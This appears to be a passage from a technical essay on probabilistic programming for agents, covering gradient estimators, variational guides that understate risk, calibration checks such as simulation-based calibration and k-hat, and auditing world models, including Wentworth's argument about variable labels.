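The reparameterised estimator uses the slope of x² at each draw, so every row is a reasonable guess at 6. The score-function estimator uses only the value of x², so it has to recover the slope by comparing draws on either side of the mean. It needs about 5,550 draws to reach a standard error of 0.2, compared with 100 for the reparameterised estimator. Subtracting a constant, called a baseline, from x² reduces the noise without changing the average estimate. With a baseline of 10, the mean of x², the variance drops to 82, which is still about twenty times that of the reparameterised estimator.

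### Discrete choices and branching programs

The score-function estimator is still used because many programs contain choices that reparameterisation can't handle. In the bridge program, ice is either present or absent. Raising its probability from 0.20 to 0.21 leaves most simulated nights unchanged and switches the rest from clear to icy, so we can't measure a slope from any individual run.

Suppose the robot crosses, and software needs the gradient of the average slip chance with respect to the probability of ice. That gradient is 0.3 − 0.01 = 0.29. When the probability of ice is 0.2, the score-function estimator returns 1.5 on icy runs and −0.0125 on clear ones. These estimates average to the correct gradient, but four runs in five have the wrong sign. Enumeration computes both cases and combines them, which gives 0.29 with no noise. This is clearly better for one variable, but with twenty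 such variables enumeration must cover more than a million combinations.

Branches cause a less visible problem, because the reparameterised estimator ignores the jump between their outcomes. For example, suppose a program returns 1 if a draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance 1 is above 0, and returns 0 otherwise. When μ is 0, the chance of returning 1 rises at a rate of 0.40 as μ increases. The estimator differentiates the program's output, which is flat everywhere except at the jump, so every draw gives a slope of 0. Since every draw gives the same wrong answer, taking more samples would not reveal the mistake.

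The same fault can occur in widely used software. Becker, Lew and colleagues point out that Pyro's default estimator assumes the density is smooth in the program's normally distributed variables. A program that branches on whether such a variable falls below a threshold can violate this assumption, which biases the gradient. Gen's default estimator can fail in a different case, when the optimiser adjusts the endpoints of a uniform distribution.

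Some programs also change how many random choices they make from run to run, for example when the number of objects is unknown. The number of objects can't change gradually from four to five, so Hamiltonian Monte Carlo can't move between them. Stan avoids this problem by allowing only models with a fixed flow of control. NET-VISA's inference adds and removes whole events instead of using gradients.

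Another option is to sample the discrete variables and keep gradients for the rest. Becker, Huot and colleagues did this for the curve with outliers. Their program holds the curve fixed while it computes each data point's probability of being an outlier and draws a new label, which is called Gibbs sampling. It then holds the labels fixed while it updates the curve's three coefficients by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and it repeats these two steps. In the paper's plots, the resulting curves follow the data closely, whereas the 100,000 random guesses had failed.

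Gradient-based methods are not always better, even for continuous variables. Becker, Huot and colleagues tested three methods on a simulated robot that had a map and had to estimate its position from noisy distances to the walls. All three kept a set of candidate positions and updated it with each reading. The version that scored a grid of possible positions and sampled near the best one took 2.4 milliseconds and needed only five candidates. Adding Hamiltonian Monte Carlo moves, which use gradients, to 200 candidates was slower and less accurate. But the robot's position had only two coordinates, and a grid over ten variables would again have 10²⁰ settings.

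### Programmable variational inference in GenJAX

Until recently, a user who wanted an unusual combination of guide, objective and gradient estimator had to derive the mathematics and write the code by hand. Mistakes are easy to make and hard to spot, because when the optimisation fails, the cause could be the algebra, the code or simply a badly chosen setting. Languages such as Pyro automate the work, but only for a fixed list of objectives.

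Becker, Lew and colleagues replace the fixed list with three user-written programs: the model, the guide, and the objective, which may be the ELBO or something else. The user labels each random choice with a way of estimating its gradient. The system converts the programs into code that simulates them and computes their densities, then converts that code into a gradient estimator for the whole objective. A static check can catch the branching error described above. If a program reparameterises a variable and then compares it with a threshold, the check rejects the program before it runs.

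The paper proves that the resulting estimator is unbiased if the objective is finite and its derivatives satisfy a technical condition, but the system checks neither assumption. Users can also ignore the static check, and may want to because it rejects some harmless programs.

The experiments test speed and flexibility. One task was Attend-Infer-Repeat, a model that explains an image by choosing how many handwritten digits it contains, then where each one is and what it looks like. The number of digits is discrete, so reparameterisation alone isn't enough. Times for one pass through the training data were:

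| Objective and estimator for discrete choices | GenJAX | Pyro |
|---|---|---|
| ELBO, score-function | 1.5 s | 12.3 s |
| ELBO, enumeration | 6.2 s | 122.9 s |
| ELBO, measure-valued | 1.7 s | not available |
| Importance-weighted, score-function | 2.3 s | 22.2 s |
| Importance-weighted, measure-valued | 3.7 s | not available |

A measure-valued estimator computes the gradient as a scaled difference between two averages. The importance-weighted objective scores the guide using several draws at once, two in this test. The combination, which Pyro did not support, gave the best results on average and converged about ten times as fast as the estimator that Pyro recommends. The raw speed advantage is harder to attribute to the new design, because GenJAX runs on JAX and Pyro runs on PyTorch.

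The overhead of automation relative to handwritten code is also less certain than the paper suggests. The paper reports about 3–10%, but its average timings imply 4% to 48%, and the timings vary widely between runs.

These results are from 2024, and later work has mostly made inference faster. The 2026 version of GenJAX runs many copies of a model or an inference algorithm in parallel. On a simple coin model, importance sampling took 0.106 milliseconds, compared with 0.105 for handwritten code. However, the number of passes through a loop must be fixed before the program runs, so a model with an unknown number of objects would need a preset maximum. *Optimising Density Computations in Probabilistic Programs via Automatic Loop Vectorisation* (Lim, Lim and colleagues, 2025) speeds up Pyro by running the passes of a loop in parallel on provisional values, then checking that the result matches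 what the original loop would have produced. Becker, Huot and colleagues suggest adding this technique to GenJAX. *AutoBayes* (2025) works towards a general theory of how to combine approximate inferences for parts of a model into one for the whole. It says gradient strategies should fit the same scheme but does not demonstrate this.

An unbiased gradient leads the optimiser towards a good guide within the chosen family, but even the best guide in that family may be far from the posterior, so the resulting belief may be inaccurate.

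### How a simple guide distorts a belief

The commonest simple guide treats every latent variable as independent of the others. For the two parcels, it would be a pair of independent normals:

```
first = sample(Normal(m1, s1))
second = sample(Normal(m2, s2))
```

The best means are 0, which is correct. If each normal has variance v, the divergence from guide to posterior is

v/0.19 − log v + a constant

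where 0.19 is 1 − 0.9². The minimum is at v = 0.19, so variational inference reports that each error has a variance of 0.19 when the true figure is 1. The sum of the errors then has variance 0.38 instead of 3.8, and the probability of an overload falls from 0.15 to about 0.0006. If the owner tolerates a 1% risk, the robot sets off, although the real risk is about one in seven.

The model in this calculation is right and the optimiser has found the true minimum, so more computing time would not change the answer. The same family includes a guide with the correct variance of 1 for each error, but its divergence is 3.43, compared with 0.83 for the overconfident guide.

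This happens because of the direction of the divergence, which averages over draws from the guide. The divergence rises sharply when the guide puts probability where the posterior has almost none, but it doesn't directly penalise the guide for missing places where the posterior has plenty. The posterior density is about 13,000 times as high where both errors are 1 as where one is 1 and the other is −1. An independent guide centred on zero has to give these two points the same density, so it can't cover the plausible point without also covering the implausible one. The divergence is smaller if the guide is narrower and gives both points less density.

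Reversing the divergence, so that the average runs over draws from the posterior, penalises the guide for what it misses:

| Distribution | Variance of each error | Variance of the sum | Chance of overload |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 1 | 3.8 | 0.15 |
| Independent normals, usual divergence | 0.19 | 0.38 | 0.0006 |
| Independent normals, reversed divergence | 1 | 2 | 0.08 |

Reversing the divergence gives each error the right variance, but the estimated chance of an overload is still only about half of what it should be, because the guide cannot represent the correlation between the errors. The reversed divergence is also harder to use because it requires samples from the posterior, which is what the software was trying to approximate.

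The approximation can also make an agent underconfident. The true variance of the difference between the two errors is 0.2, but the usual fit gives 0.38, so a robot that only needed to know which parcel was heavier would be less sure than it should be. Whether the approximation is safe therefore depends on what the agent needs to know.

### Richer guides and their costs

For the parcels, one more parameter is enough. The guide can let the second error depend on the first:

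```
second = sample(Normal(m2 + a * first, s2))
```

This guide is the exact posterior when a = 0.9, the first error has a variance of 1, and the second has a variance of 0.19 once the first is known. The same approach works for any number of normal variables if the guide includes a covariance for each pair. But 1,000 latent variables then need 500,500 variances and covariances instead of 1,000 variances. An author can leave out most of the pairs, but must first decide which variables are related.

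Some posteriors have shapes that no normal distribution can match. In an example from Becker, Lew and colleagues, the plausible values of two latent variables lie around a circle. An independent normal guide, trained with the ELBO, covered only one edge of the circle. The paper tests two repairs, which can also be combined.

One repair is to draw several candidates from the simple guide, weight them by how well they match the posterior, and keep one at random according to the weights. With 30 candidates, the samples covered a much larger part of the circle. This requires 30 evaluations of the model for every sample, and it works only if some candidates fall where the posterior probability is high. Thirty draws from the overconfident guide for the parcels would have a 98% chance of including no overload. The importance-weighted objective addresses this problem by training the guide to produce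 good candidates. The reweighted samples are then a better source for the agent's belief than the guide, which may describe it poorly.

The other repair adds a helper variable to the guide. For the circle, the guide first draws an angle and then uses it to place the two latent variables. Computing the density of a point then requires summing over every angle that could have produced it, so software has to estimate it by sampling. With the crudest estimate, the lower bound was −9.75, worse than the simple guide's −8.08. Using five helper samples raised it to −8.18, and combining the helper variable with importance weighting, with five samples for each, raised it to −7.33.

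Neural networks can supply still more flexible guides. Even when the guide is handwritten, an auditor has a second program to read alongside the model, because some assumptions, such as the independence of the two parcel errors, appear only in the guide.

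## How to check that the computed uncertainty is right

The overconfident guide for the two parcels gave an overload risk of 0.0006 when it should have been 0.15. We could not have seen the error from its output alone. We knew the exact answer, but an auditor usually doesn't. An auditor needs to check three things separately: whether the computation matches the model's posterior, whether the model matches the data, and whether events to which the agent assigns a 70% probability happen 70% of the time.

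A good answer to one of these questions doesn't guarantee a good answer to the others. Suppose the footbridge is icy on 7% of nights instead of the 20% in the program. Exact inference still gives a 0.69 probability of ice after an alarm, but the actual frequency is 0.40. A faulty algorithm that returned 0.4 would be wrong about the program's posterior but well calibrated by luck. If the 20% is right, an algorithm that ignores the alarm and always returns 0.2 is also calibrated, but it would send the robot across every time.

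Good predictions also don't show that the computed uncertainty is right. *Yes, but Did It Work?* (Yao, Vehtari and colleagues, 2018) fitted an independent guide to simulated datasets with increasingly correlated inputs. As the correlation increased, the guide got further from the posterior, but its predictions on new data scored better because the outcomes had become easier to predict.

### Checks on sampling

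The usual check on Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and similar methods is to run several chains of samples from different starting points and see whether they agree. A statistic called R-hat measures this for one quantity at a time:

R-hat = standard deviation of all draws pooled ÷ typical standard deviation within a chain

The robot could be in either of two identical corridors ten metres apart. If two of the four chains settle in each corridor, the variance is 1 within each chain and 26 in the pooled draws, so R-hat is about 5.1, when it should be close to 1. But if all four chains start in the same corridor, R-hat is 1.00 even though the draws miss half the posterior. With random starting points, this happens one time in eight.

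The traditional R-hat also had flaws that more chains would not fix. In *Rank-normalization, folding, and localization*, Vehtari, Gelman and colleagues (2019) gave one chain in four only a third of the variance of the others. The old statistic stayed well under its usual limit of 1.1 in all 1,000 repetitions because the chains had the same mean. Their replacement uses the ranks of the draws and also compares how spread out the chains are. They recommend at least four chains, an R-hat below 1.01, and an effective sample size (the number of independent draws that would give the same information) above 400.

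Four hundred independent draws are enough to estimate the parcels' overload risk, but they have a 67% chance of missing an event with a probability of one in a thousand. Vehtari and colleagues therefore measure the tails of a distribution separately from its centre.

Hamiltonian Monte Carlo software also warns of a divergent trajectory if the energy of the simulated puck shoots up. This often means the landscape curves too sharply for the step size, so the chain may be missing part of the posterior. A common cause is a funnel-shaped posterior. Suppose a model gives each of 50 bridges its own slip rate and also infers how much the rates vary. If the rates hardly vary, all 50 must be nearly equal, which confines the puck to a narrow neck. The puck has much more room if the rates vary a lot, so no single step size suits both regions.

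*Posterior SBC* (Säilynoja, Schmitt and colleagues, 2025) points to a funnel-shaped distribution where R-hat did not detect the bias, even with very long chains. Divergences revealed it in that example, but they have missed problems elsewhere and also raise false alarms. Neither R-hat nor divergences give the direction or size of an error.

### Simulation-based calibration

Simulation-based calibration, or SBC, creates cases where the truth is known. Talts, Betancourt and colleagues (2018), in *Validating Bayesian Inference Algorithms with Simulation-Based Calibration*, set out the procedure:

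1. Draw a true setting of the latent variables from the prior.
2. Run the model to simulate observations from that setting.
3. Run the inference algorithm on the observations and take, for example, 100 draws from its posterior.
4. Count how many draws fall below the true value. This count is the truth's rank.

If inference is exact, every rank from 0 to 100 is equally common after many repetitions, because the true value is then one more draw from the posterior. Too many ranks at both ends mean that the computed posteriors are too narrow, and too many in the middle mean that they are too wide. If the counts rise or fall steadily from one end to the other, the posteriors are biased.

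For the parcels, we can calculate how often the truth would fall outside the central 95% of the computed distribution, if every simulated pair of readings gave a posterior of the same shape:

| Distribution | One parcel's error | Sum of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Exact posterior | 5% | 5% |
| Independent normals, usual divergence | 39% | 54% |
| Independent normals, reversed divergence | 5% | 16% |

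The overconfident guide fails the check immediately. The guide fitted with the reversed divergence passes it for each parcel and fails only for the sum, which is the quantity the robot needs.

Talts and colleagues tested Stan's algorithms on a simple linear regression with 10,000 simulated datasets. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo passed, but Stan's automatic variational inference was strongly biased for the slope. Hamiltonian Monte Carlo also failed on a model with a funnel-shaped posterior, until the researchers rewrote the model in an equivalent form that was easier to sample from.

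The errors SBC can detect depend on which quantities the tester ranks. In *Simulation-Based Calibration Checking for Bayesian Computation*, Modrák, Moon and colleagues (2022) tested a posterior that had the right spread for each of two latent variables but omitted the correlation between them. Each variable passed the check on its own, but ranking their sum, difference or product revealed the error. The problem grows with the number of variables. *Separating Intrinsic Ambiguity from Estimation Uncertainty in Deep Generative Models* (2026) warns that a posterior can pass a test for every coordinate and still be badly wrong about the correlations between them, so it also ranks summaries of the whole vector, such as its length.

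An algorithm that ignores the data can also pass. If a guide always gives ice a probability of 0.2, its draws have the same distribution as truths drawn from the prior, so the ranks look perfect. Modrák and colleagues solve this by ranking the likelihood, which depends on the observations as well as the state. In the bridge example, the true state matches the alarm (ice with an alarm, or no ice with silence) in 90% of simulations. The guide's draws match it in only 64% (0.26 × 0.2 + 0.74 × 0.8).

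In their experiments, this needed only a handful of simulations to expose an algorithm that returned the prior. Smaller faults were harder to detect. When the algorithm ignored one data point out of 20, the fault barely showed in the likelihood of the whole dataset, even after 1,000 simulations, but it did show in the likelihood of the ignored point. A model that returns the prior would pass only those joint calibration tests that rank the latent variables without the data, although *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* (2026) says it would pass any.

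### When averages hide errors

SBC averages over the prior, so an algorithm can pass even if it is overconfident for some datasets and underconfident for others. Säilynoja and colleagues propose posterior SBC, which focuses the test on the dataset at hand. They fit the model to the real data, draw parameter values from that posterior to treat as true, simulate further data from each draw, and infer the parameters again from the real and simulated data together.

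Their first example was a funnel model with 50 groups of five observations, written in two mathematically equivalent ways. Ordinary SBC with 500 simulations showed no problem with either version. Posterior SBC showed that each version was miscalibrated for one of two datasets. R-hat and divergences had also raised warnings in these cases, so posterior SBC was mainly useful for showing the direction of the error in the estimates.

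The second example, a model of hare and lynx numbers, had the opposite result. Ordinary SBC showed a fault, but it came from implausible settings that the historical data ruled out, and posterior SBC showed none. Some posteriors had two peaks, and randomly started chains could get stuck in the less probable one, so the team chose better starting points with a fast variational method.

In the third example, a trained neural network did the inference for a model of human decisions. It passed ordinary SBC but was badly miscalibrated for one latent variable on both real datasets tested.

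Posterior SBC can also miss errors. It usually draws the truths with the algorithm under test, so it doesn't detect an error that appears in both those truths and the inferences checked against them. Säilynoja and colleagues consider this very unlikely, but it would happen with a guide that always gives ice a probability of 0. Every truth drawn from this guide is a clear bridge, and the guide then infers a clear bridge again. Ordinary SBC would catch the error, because about 20% of the truths drawn from the prior are icy and none of the guide's draws are.

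### Importance weights and k-hat

Importance weights can check a guide on a single real observation. Suppose a guide gives ice a probability of 0.2 after an alarm. The joint probability of ice and an alarm is 0.18, so each icy draw gets a weight of 0.18/0.2 = 0.9. The joint probability of no ice and an alarm is 0.08, so each clear draw gets a weight of 0.08/0.8 = 0.1. Among 1,000 draws, about 200 are icy and 800 are clear, with total weights of 180 and 80. The reweighted probability of ice is 180/260, or 0.69, which is correct and shows that the guide's 0.2 is too low.

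The weights also show how far off the guide was. They are all equal if the guide matches the posterior, and more uneven the worse it fits:

| Guide's probability of ice | Icy draws in 1,000 | Weight of an icy draw | Weight of a clear draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 692 | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| 0.2 | 200 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | about 1 | 180 | 0.08 |
| 0 | 0 | none | 0.08 |

With a guide probability of 0.001, the reweighted probability of ice depends on how many draws happen to be icy. It is 0 if none are, which has a 37% chance of happening, 0.69 if one is, and 0.82 if two are. With a guide probability of 0, no draw is ever icy and every weight is 0.08, so checking whether the weights are even doesn't reveal the error. The average weight should be 0.26, the overall probability of an alarm, but in a realistic model nobody knows that number.

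For continuous variables, the usual sign of trouble is a few very large weights. Yao and colleagues measure this with a score called k-hat, which they calculate by fitting a generalised Pareto distribution, a standard model of extreme values, to the largest weights (the top 95 when there are 1,000 draws). A larger k-hat means a heavier tail, in which rare draws dominate the average. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (2015) finds that reweighting works well when k-hat is below 0.5, is still practical up to 0.7, and is unreliable above that. The method also replaces the largest weights with smoothed values to reduce noise.

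Yao and colleagues' tests, which date from 2018, gave the following results for automatic variational inference:

| Task | k-hat |
|---|---|
| Regression with 100 coefficients | 0.61 |
| The same, with the optimiser stopped too early | 4.4 |
| Funnel model of eight schools | 1.00 |
| The same, rewritten in an easier form | 0.64 |
| Leukaemia classifier with 7,129 features | 9.8 |

For the parcels, the tail can be worked out exactly. The check would reject the overconfident guide, which has a k of 0.9. The guide fitted with the reversed divergence has a k of 0.47, which counts as good, even though its estimate of the overload risk is about half the true value. Reweighting its draws would correct the estimate. A low k-hat is therefore a reason to trust the reweighted draws, but an agent that keeps using the guide directly would still underestimate the risk.

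Later experience with k-hat is mixed. *Validated Variational Inference via Practical Posterior Error Bounds* (Huggins, Kasprzak and colleagues, 2019) found poor approximations that had low k-hat values. *Variational Inference for Acceleration of SN Ia Photometric Distance Estimation with BayeSN* (2024), which estimates distances to supernovae, found no apparent relation between k-hat and the errors in its distances. This second result is weaker evidence against k-hat than it seems, because a guide can be wrong about the full posterior and still have its centre in the right place.

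With many latent variables, some part of the guide nearly always fits badly, so k-hat tends to rise. A separate score for each variable would be more informative, but Yao and colleagues warn that such scores are hard to compute and can be misleadingly low. *Fast Variational Boosting for Latent Variable Models* (2025) has a partial solution for models in which each data point has its own latent variables. It holds the shared variables fixed, computes a k-hat for each data point's own variables, and uses the 0.7 limit to decide which parts of the guide to improve.

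A posterior with several peaks is harder to check. Yao and colleagues describe one with 80% of its probability in one peak and 20% in another, far away. A guide that fits either peak alone has constant weights and a k of 0, just like the guide that misses ice. They expect that a missed peak will usually affect other variables enough in practice to raise k-hat, as it did in the leukaemia example, but this isn't guaranteed.

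### Bounds and proofs

A bound would be more useful than a score because it would limit how wrong the answer could be. Huggins and colleagues start by bounding the unknown log evidence from below and above. The lower bound is the ELBO, and the upper bound, in its simplest form, is half the logarithm of the average squared weight. With the bridge guide at 0.2, the bounds are −1.86 and −0.89, so the probability of an alarm is between 0.16 and 0.41. The gap between the bounds, 0.98, is also an upper bound on the divergence from guide to posterior, which is actually 0.52.

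But the guide can be badly wrong even when the divergence is small. Huggins and colleagues construct cases where the divergence is below 0.12 and the posterior's variance is arbitrarily many times the guide's. They therefore convert the gap into a bound on the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one would have to move probability to turn the guide into the posterior. If this distance is at most ε, the guide's mean and standard deviations are each within ε of the true ones. The conversion needs assumptions about how quickly the guide's tails fall off. The bound also doesn't directly limit the error in the probability of crossing a threshold, such as the overload risk.

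The software estimates both limits from the guide's own draws, so the estimates miss the ice again. If every weight is 0.08, both estimates are −2.53 and the gap is zero, as if the guide were exact. The true upper limit is infinite, but its estimate stays at −2.53 however many draws the software takes.

Analysing the program's text avoids this problem. Suppose an analyser has examined only the clear branch of the bridge program, which contributes 0.08. The icy branch has a prior probability of 0.2 and a likelihood of at most 1, so it contributes between 0 and 0.2. The posterior probability of ice is then between 0 and 0.2/0.28 = 0.71. This range is too wide to act on, but it doesn't rule out ice, and examining the icy branch narrows it to 0.69. *Guaranteed Bounds for Posterior Inference in Universal Probabilistic Programming* (2022) addresses guaranteed bounds for programs in general-purpose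 languages. An analyser has far more to examine when a program has many branches or continuous variables.

Other proofs deal with the algorithm. Becker, Lew and colleagues, whose system has provably unbiased gradients, write that earlier verification of variational inference mostly covered specific properties in restricted languages. One such property is absolute continuity, which means that one distribution gives no probability to anything another rules out. The ELBO requires that the guide never propose anything impossible under the model, and a guide that never proposes ice satisfies this. Importance weighting requires the reverse, that the guide can propose everything the posterior allows. A proof of this second property would fail for the guide that omits ice, but a guide that gives ice a probability of 0.001 would still pass.

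### Data unlike the simulations

SBC simulates its data from the model, so it can't show whether the model matches the real world. Predictive checks are the usual way to test that, but Säilynoja and colleagues note that they tend to understate misfit because they use the same data to fit the posterior and to test it. Their results also depend on how accurately the posterior is computed. *Aggregated Posterior Predictive Checks for Generative Modeling* (2026) proves that its version of the check is calibrated with variational inference only under several conditions, one of which limits the error of the variational fit. A failed check could therefore mean that either the model or the variational fit is poor.

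The most direct test of calibration uses real cases whose true values someone has measured. *Flow Matching Calibration for Simulation-Based Inference under Model Misspecification* (2025) ran the ranking test on 1,000 such held-out cases, with a simulator that did not match the data. In a test problem with normal distributions, neural networks trained only on simulations failed the test. Methods that also learned from measured cases came close to passing when they had 1,000 of them. *Approximate posterior recalibration* (2026) adjusts the computed intervals until they are roughly calibrated. But it draws the test cases from a model, so the adjustment is only as relevant as that model.

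### What an agent could check while it acts

Some of these checks take too long to run while the agent is operating. Posterior SBC on the hare and lynx model took 2.5 hours for 500 simulations, so a robot waiting at a bridge could not use it. With a trained inference network, the whole test takes a few seconds, which might be fast enough for decisions that aren't urgent. Otherwise, developers should run SBC before deployment and again after any change to the model or the algorithm.

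Importance weights take little enough computation to use for most decisions, since each draw needs only one evaluation of the model and one of the guide. The agent can compute k-hat from the weights and take a cautious action, such as going round by the road, when k-hat exceeds 0.7. It can also run four chains in parallel and compute R-hat if it already uses sampling and has time for the chains to converge.

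The agent can guard against a guide that misses ice by taking a tenth of its draws from the prior. The combined guide then gives ice a probability of 0.02. About 20 draws in 1,000 are icy, each with a weight of 9, and the reweighted probability is 0.69 again. The very uneven weights also reveal the fault. This protection weakens with many latent variables, because draws from the prior rarely land near a peak that the guide has missed.

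Calibration in use takes longer to establish because the agent has to wait for outcomes. Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 trials without a failure. The agent's own choices also limit which outcomes it can record. If the robot avoids the bridge whenever the alarm sounds, it never finds out whether it would have slipped, so someone else has to check the bridge.

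## What it takes to audit a world model

Besides checking that an agent's probabilities are calibrated, an overseer needs to know what they are about and what they rest on, and for that somebody has to open the model and work through it. An auditor of the bridge program would have five tasks:

1. List the variables and assumptions. The program has four main variables (`ice`, `alarm`, `cross` and `slip`) and five fixed probabilities. It also assumes, though no line states it, that the alarm bears on the chance of a slip only through what it reveals about ice.
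2. Change an assumption and see what happens to the decision.
3. Trace a prediction to its grounds. The 0.21 chance of a slip comes from the 0.69 for ice and the two slip rates, and the 0.69 comes from the prior and the alarm's error rates. The trail through the code ends there, so the auditor has to ask the author where those numbers came from.
4. Compare a variable with the thing it names. Someone goes to the bridge after alarms and counts how often there is ice.
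5. Repeat the computation on the same observations, preferably with different software.

For the second task, the auditor could change one number at a time and look for the point at which the robot should cross after an alarm. The owner's limit on the chance of a slip is still 0.2.

| Number in the program | Value | The robot should cross if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Prior probability of ice | 0.2 | below 0.17 |
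| Alarm, given ice | 0.9 | below 0.76 |
| Alarm, given no ice | 0.1 | above 0.12 |
| Slip, given ice | 0.3 | below 0.28 |
| Slip, given no ice | 0.01 | no value changes the choice |

The decision is most sensitive to the slip rate on ice and would reverse if that rate dropped by about 5%. An auditor with time to check only one number should ask for the evidence behind this rate.

### Readable, traceable, correct

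A model is readable if a person can say what its parts are and how they fit together. It is traceable if someone can follow an output back to the inputs and assumptions that produced it. It is correct if its variables and probabilities match the world. People can easily mistake one of these properties for evidence of the others. The two programs that fixed the slip rate, one at 0.2 and the other at 0.9, were both readable and traceable but incorrect.

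Neural networks are traceable in a strict sense, because anyone with the weights can repeat every multiplication, but few people would call the resulting very long record of arithmetic an explanation. Large decision trees have a milder version of this problem. In a tree big enough to imitate a language model, an auditor could follow any single decision from root to leaf but would still have to run the tree to find out what it does in a new situation.

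*Position* (2026), a paper on how to define interpretability, includes two conditions that separate these issues. The model's units should correspond to units people use, so that "red" in the model matches "red" for a human. The model should also come from a class that its user can reason about, so whether it is readable depends partly on the user. Someone who can only reason in linear terms, for example, needs a linear model.

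### Wentworth's argument about labels

The first of those conditions is harder to meet than it looks. John Wentworth (2022), in *Deep Learning Systems Are Not Less Interpretable Than Logic/Probability/Etc*, argues that models like the bridge program look understandable mainly because somebody gave the variables helpful names. His example is a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables directly influence which others. In it, the season affects both the rain and the use of a sprinkler, either of these can wet the pavement, and a wet pavement is slippery. His argument runs as follows:

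1. To interpret a model is to know what its internal parts correspond to in the world.
2. The mathematics ignores the labels. The same network could describe how the season affects bedroom temperature and exercise, how both affect sleep, and how sleep affects the next day's work.
3. A label is therefore no evidence that a variable corresponds to the thing it names.
4. Finding out what an unlabelled node stands for is the same problem as finding out what a neuron stands for, and nobody is better at solving it for one than for the other.

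Wentworth adds that we may be lucky that deep learning is ahead, because nobody assumes they know what an unlabelled neuron means, while people can easily make that mistake with a node called "sprinkler".

We can test the argument by replacing the names in the bridge program with random strings:

```
def q7(v2, k9):
    m4 = sample(Bernoulli(0.2))
    if m4:
        t1, h8 = 0.9, 0.3
    else:
        t1, h8 = 0.1, 0.01
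    observe(Bernoulli(t1), k9)
    z3 = False
    if v2:
        z3 = sample(Bernoulli(h8))
    return m4, z3
```

The mathematics never depends on the labels. If `k9` is true, the probability of `m4` is 0.69, and if `v2` is also true, the probability of `z3` is 0.21. A hospital could use the program unchanged, with `m4` as an infection, `k9` as a positive test, `v2` as the decision to operate and `z3` as a complication.

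The claim that a label is no evidence also survives, at least for latent variables. An auditor of the robot can recover most of the meanings from the wiring. `k9` gets its value from the microphone, `v2` matches a command to the motors, and the auditor can compare `z3` with what the wheels do. But `m4` isn't wired to anything. Suppose the program's five probabilities were 0.1, 0.98, 0.18, 0.532 and 0.0164 instead of 0.2, 0.9, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.01. Then, up to rounding:

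| | Original numbers | New numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of an alarm | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Chance of a slip after an alarm | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Chance of a slip after silence | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| Probability of `m4` after an alarm | 0.69 | 0.38 |

The two versions make the same predictions about everything the robot can record, so crossing the bridge every night for years would not show which is right. Both could name the variable `ice`, but they give different probabilities that ice is there. This is a failure of identifiability, meaning that the data cannot determine what the variable stands for or what its value is. A person at the bridge could settle it fairly quickly by checking for ice after each alarm, because over 20 alarms the first version predicts about 14 icy nights and the second about 8.

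A label is still useful to an auditor because it records what the author intended. An auditor who is told that `m4` means ice can check the bridge for ice, instead of having to think of ice, wet leaves and spilt oil and check for each one. It makes sense to treat the label as a hypothesis and ask who has tested it.

Interpreting the mystery variable in the bridge program is the same kind of problem as interpreting a neuron, but much smaller. A researcher studying a neuron also looks at what activates it and what changes when it is altered. The bridge program has only one mystery variable, and four lines of code show everything it affects, while a neural network may have millions of neurons, each linked to thousands of others.

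Wentworth's definition of interpretation is the weakest step in the argument, because it covers only one of the auditor's tasks. Even if the variables have random names, the auditor can list them, change them, trace predictions and repeat the computation. They can see that `k9` has only one possible cause besides chance, and so discover that the program makes no allowance for a broken device. They need to know what `m4` means only when they compare the program with the world. But an overseer who can't make that comparison doesn't know what the agent believes, so the argument holds for the task that matters most here.

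### What structure adds

The argument came up again a few months later in the discussion of Krueger's *Cars and Elephants* (2022), which compares two ways to get an AI system that people understand. The essay likens building one from parts designed for the purpose to repairing a broken car, and taking apart a finished neural network to trying to make an elephant safe to drive. Wentworth replied that the supposed car is really a Flintstones car, which looks like a car only if we hide the legs running underneath.

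Krueger answered that much of interpretability is about how a system uses its concepts, and that the argument about labels doesn't apply to this. One purpose of combining neural networks with symbolic methods is to enforce properties such as modularity, the division of a system into separate parts. Wentworth partly agreed, but objected that if the parts pass each other symbols whose meaning nobody has established, the same problem arises at every connection.

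Krueger also pointed out that a symbol can have the right meaning without anyone being justified in thinking so. An auditor needs that justification, which Krueger thinks could come from inspecting the system's internals, from a theory of which training methods produce the right meanings, or from experiments. The visits to the bridge are one such experiment, and they don't require understanding the code.

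A commenter on Wentworth's post argued that it matters what each part of a system was optimised to do. In a self-driving car, engineers can train one component to predict lane boundaries and measure how well it does. If they instead train the whole car to steer well, the network may contain something that tracks lanes, but no component was trained for that task and there is no ready-made test of it. The same applies to dividing a system into a world model, an inference algorithm and a planner. Wentworth accepted that this makes a probabilistic model more interpretable for a given size, but said the central problem remains. The commenter agreed that for a learned probabilistic model the difference is mostly one of degree. Training the parts separately also usually gives worse performance than optimising everything together.

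Another reply is that knowing the algorithm is valuable even when the variable names mean nothing. If researchers took a neural network apart and discovered that it performs Bayesian inference on a large Bayesian network, they would count this as a great success even if they could not name a single node. Anyone who writes the Bayesian network directly starts with that knowledge. Wentworth said he at least partly accepted this, and an auditor has reason to accept more of it. Even with random names, the words `sample` and `observe` show that 0.2 is a prior and that the program conditions on `k9`. The auditor therefore knows what the right answer would be and can test the inference against it, as simulation-based calibration does, whereas a neural network that outputs 0.69 directly provides no such standard.

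Koen Holtman, commenting on Krueger's essay, compared a neural network to a program written by an amateur who knew nothing about the subject and adjusted the code until it passed every test. He wrote that software engineers who need provable safety gave up long ago on proving things about code like that, and now design for provable safety from the start. LawrenceC, another commenter, objected in 2022 that nobody knew how to build by hand a system that could do what GPT-3 did, and systems have become far more capable since. But LawrenceC also admitted that researchers had not yet recovered from a large network any algorithm that people couldn't have written more easily themselves.

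### How much a person can read

Some very large models are readable. Commenters on Wentworth's post named simulators of physical scenes (the Unity game engine), light (Pixar's RenderMan), and global epidemics (GLEAMviz). No one understands the whole of any of them, but a specialist can open a module and find out what it does. These examples show that a model can be understandable and still useful.

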